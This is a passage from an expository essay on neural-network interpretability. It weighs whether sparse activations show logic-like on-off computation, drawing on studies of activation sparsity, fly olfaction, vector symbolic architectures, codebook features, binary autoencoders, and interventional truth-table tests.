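where *G* is the total squared gradient for the weights into the layer, **x** is the layer's input, and *g* is the loss's sensitivity to one activation. *G* is closely related to flatness, with lower values for flatter solutions.

An equation like this can't show which quantity drives the others. But Peng and colleagues found that the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training. They also changed the architecture in ways meant to reduce the ratio, and this made the activations at least 36% sparser in relative terms when the trained networks processed images or text. The equation doesn't depend on what the neurons represent.

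Training with noise can also make activations sparse. Bricken trained networks to reconstruct small photographs after adding noise, and the more noise he added, the fewer neurons were active. A neuron that is usually far below its threshold blocks the noise in its inputs. When it does fire, a large activation makes noise unlikely to switch it off. The networks stayed sparse after he gradually removed the noise, and many neurons had become edge detectors.

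### Near-zero activations in current models

Most current language models use smooth activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to decide what counts as inactive. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues measure how many activations they can set to zero while keeping at least 99% of a model's accuracy (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025). They keep the activations with the largest absolute values until these make up a chosen fraction of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the fraction is 80%, the 5 and the 3 are kept. Larger models could generally have more of their activations set to zero.

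This tolerance is weak evidence of on-off variables. If a vector's entries follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero, deleting the half closest to zero removes only about 7% of its squared length, even though the vector isn't discrete. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the vectors entering a layer tolerated about as much deletion as its gate activations, although no activation function pushes the entries of those vectors towards zero. Larger models used a smaller share of their dimensions, so redundancy may explain why they tolerated more deletion.

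### Sparse codes that compute something else

The edge patterns that Olshausen and Field learned from photographs are sparse, but their activity is graded. The same pattern can represent a faint edge or a sharp one with different weights, so no value in the code is simply true or false.

The fruit fly's sense of smell shows that neurons can be sparsely active without each having a short description. Signals from about 50 types of smell receptor reach roughly 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and each Kenyon cell receives signals from about six types. In 2013 Sophie Caron and her colleagues found no sign of order in these connections, although later maps of the wiring have shown some. An inhibitory neuron silences most of the Kenyon cells, leaving about 5% active.

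In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha showed that this arrangement works like a method computer scientists use to find similar items in large collections. Similar smells activate overlapping sets of cells, so the fly can apply what it has learned about one smell to similar ones. A Kenyon cell resembles an AND in responding to a combination of inputs, but its inputs are graded, and whether it stays active depends on how its total compares with those of the other cells.

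Six inputs can be chosen from 50 in 15.9 million ways. If the choices were entirely random, specifying them would take about 24 bits per cell, or about 48,000 bits for all 2,000 cells. A much shorter description could cover the whole system: connect each cell to six random inputs and keep only the most active 5% of cells. This explains the code well, but it describes random mixing and competition rather than a formula whose variables each match a cell.

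### Logic without sparsity

Computer processors run exact logic on dense codes. An eight-bit register that holds every number from 0 to 255 equally often has four bits on, on average. To add two numbers, the processor computes each bit of the answer as

*a* XOR *b* XOR *c*,

where *a* and *b* are bits of the two numbers and *c* is the carry. If *a* is on half the time, independently of the others, the result is also on half the time. An AND of two such bits is on a quarter of the time, but a long chain of XORs never becomes sparse.

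Logic also survives if we reverse the meaning of every bit. Suppose A and B are each true on 1% of inputs, so a unit for A AND B is almost always off. We could instead use units for "not A" and "not B", each on 99% of the time, and replace the AND with

(NOT A) OR (NOT B),

which is the opposite of A AND B. The computation is the same, but almost every unit is now active almost all the time. ReLU networks treat the two versions differently, because a neuron at zero passes nothing on, so training may prefer the sparse one. That preference would come from the neurons rather than from logic.

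In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. They recorded the switching of its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran three video games, and disabled the transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but their function was not specific to that game. Others switched in step with the brightness of a pixel on the screen. These methods did not reveal the registers and adders in the chip's design, so failing to find logic with them is poor evidence that a system has none.

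Engineers can also train networks made entirely of logic gates. In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) give each gate two inputs and fix the wiring at random. Training then selects which of the 16 two-input logic functions each gate computes. During training, each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16, with values between 0 and 1. Afterwards, each gate keeps only its most heavily weighted function. The networks recognise handwritten digits with over 97.5% accuracy.

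Logic gate networks have very sparse connections, but the method doesn't limit how many gates output 1. For any pair of inputs, exactly eight of the 16 possible two-input functions output 1, so on average half the gates in a layer of randomly chosen gates output 1, whatever the inputs. Training could change this proportion.

Dense codes can represent symbols as well as bits. Smolensky proposed combining two symbols by multiplying every entry of one symbol's vector by every entry of the other's. Pentti Kanerva developed a related scheme in which each symbol is a random string of, say, 10,000 bits, about half of them on. Such systems are called vector symbolic architectures.

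Dense codes can solve the coloured-shapes pairing problem. In Kanerva's scheme, we combine "red" with "circle" by taking the XOR of their strings, and do the same for "blue" and "square". We then merge the two results, keeping each bit on which they agree and choosing at random where they differ. To find the circle's colour, we take the XOR of the merged string with "circle". The result matches "red" on about 7,500 of its 10,000 bits, while an unrelated string matches on about 5,000, give or take 50. This recovers the right pairing, although no single bit means red, circle or anything else. People designed these schemes to work this way, so they show what dense codes can do but don't show what trained networks learn.

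### How far sparsity should move a belief

An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that we would find sparsity 90% of the time in networks that compute something logic-like and 80% of the time in those that don't. If we start by giving logic an even chance, then after finding sparsity its probability is

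0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

Finding no sparsity would be more informative. Its probabilities are 10% and 20%, so our belief in logic would fall to 33%.

More examples of sparsity would raise the probability of logic-like computation only slowly. Raising it from 50% to 90% would take 19 independent findings of this kind. Sparsity in 19 layers of one network wouldn't be enough, because the same training process may have made all of them sparse.

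The table gives similar invented probabilities for other observations, each taken on its own and starting from an even chance.

| Observation | Probability if logic-like | Probability otherwise | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity that a TopK gate guarantees | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Sparsity that nobody imposed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Units that are nearly on or off, which nobody imposed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
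| Gate-like responses to interventions | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |

The real probabilities are unknown and depend on the kind of network. For transformers with ReLU neurons, the probability of sparsity without logic-like computation is probably high, because in the lazy-neuron experiments training made them sparse even when there was nothing to learn. That probability might be low for a network whose training didn't favour inactive neurons. If it were 30% instead of 80%, finding sparsity would raise the belief in logic-like computation to 75%.

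Researchers could estimate the second probability by training the same architecture on random data and comparing the results. In the ViT experiment, the first four layers were sparser with random images than with real ones, while the last few layers were denser. The structure in real images therefore did not increase sparsity in every layer.

### Are the values nearly on or off?

A better test is to examine the values that active units take in the basis where the nonlinearity acts. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of ordinary neurons in that basis without imposing a dictionary, which is a better starting point than sparsity in latents. But a small set of neurons could still be doing arithmetic rather than logic. If the neurons represent true-or-false variables, the exact strength of their activations shouldn't matter much.

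Active SAE latents vary a great deal in strength. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that the middle 90% of active values ranged from 319 to 1,832 in one layer of Gemma 3 27B, a Google language model. Some of this range may reflect differences between latents rather than variation within each one. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of the threshold, so most were clearly on. However, this type of SAE sets every value below the threshold to zero, so the gap between off and on is part of its design.

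Another approach is to force the values to be on or off and see how much worse the network performs. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced activations inside a transformer with the sum of the *k* most similar vectors from a learned codebook. They added each of these at full strength, so every vector in the codebook was either on or off. They then trained the whole network further so that it could adapt.

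One test used sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The original network made valid moves 96.8% of the time. When every attention head and every block of neurons was limited to one code at a time, this fell to 63.7%. With 128 codes, it recovered to 95.8%. But a sum of 128 vectors chosen from 20,000 can approximate a graded quantity quite well, so this recovery is weak evidence that the network's own variables are on or off.

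The network with one code still gave a clear example of discrete variables. Some codes identified particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. This shows that the codes carry the state, but the network could be looking up the next state rather than working it out with AND, OR and NOT.

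The restriction hurt performance more on ordinary text. A model with 410 million weights had a loss of 2.41 without codes. With eight codes in each attention head, its loss was 2.74, about the same as the 2.72 of an unrestricted model with 160 million weights. Performance was much worse when the researchers kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only the codebooks. The original activations evidently contained graded information that the model used, and further training allowed it to rely on that information less.

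### Newer tests with on-off latents

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) applies the same idea to SAEs and transcoders by restricting their latents to 0 or 1, without retraining the language model. In a model with 135 million weights, replacing a layer's output with a binary transcoder's prediction raised the loss more than using an ordinary transcoder's prediction did.

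The average binary latent was easier to label than the average ordinary one, but some binary latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. No ordinary latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues gave more weight to latents that fired often, the ordinary ones generally scored slightly better. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the binary latents scored better with or without this weighting, but that result comes from a single training run.

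Quirke and colleagues call their main result negative. They suspect that polysemanticity can't be removed entirely, which they say would mean that the mind is not built from "logical atoms". Graded variables are a simpler explanation for the frequent latents, and could produce this result even if every variable were monosemantic. For example, if a variable with a single meaning is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, three on-off latents worth ½, ¼ and ⅛ can represent it to within an eighth. Each latent would be on half the time, and its pattern of firing would look meaningless on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that not all variables are on-off than that polysemanticity is unavoidable.

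In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained on-off latents, none of them frequently active, by penalizing high entropy and latents that vary together. They tested the method on artificial vectors, each the sum of a random selection from *r* fixed directions. The estimated entropy closely matched the true value of *r* bits, so the method works when the underlying variables are on or off. For language models, they also let several bits combine into one graded value, because rounding to single bits loses information. Because the penalties make the latents sparse, their sparsity is not evidence about the model.

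Together, these tests suggest that language models depend partly on graded values, though some variables may be close to on or off. Many of the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still worked when each node was limited to two values. Even a clear split between on and off would not show that the computation is logic-like, because training with noise also pushes active neurons far from their thresholds.

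### Does the unit respond like a gate?

The most direct test is to control a unit's inputs and see whether it follows a truth table. Suppose two units, A and B, feed a third unit, C. An analyst sets A and B to each of the four combinations of off and on, using values that occur on real inputs, and records C. The quantity

C(1, 1) − C(1, 0) − C(0, 1) + C(0, 0)

then measures how far the combined effect of A and B differs from the sum of their separate effects.

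| What C computes | Both off | One on | Both on | Difference from a sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A XOR B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| A × B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The test easily distinguishes logic from simple addition, which a sparse code can also support, but it cannot distinguish an AND from a product, because the two agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1. To tell them apart, the analyst has to use values between 0 and 1. When A and B are both one half, a product gives one quarter, while the usual ReLU neuron for AND gives zero. When A is 2 and B is 1, the product and the neuron both give 2, whereas a true AND gate would still give 1.

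If A and B are often half on, a truth table is an incomplete description because it leaves out their strengths. If they are always close to 0 or 1, a gate and a product make nearly the same predictions on every input the network actually receives, so it is fair to call C an AND.
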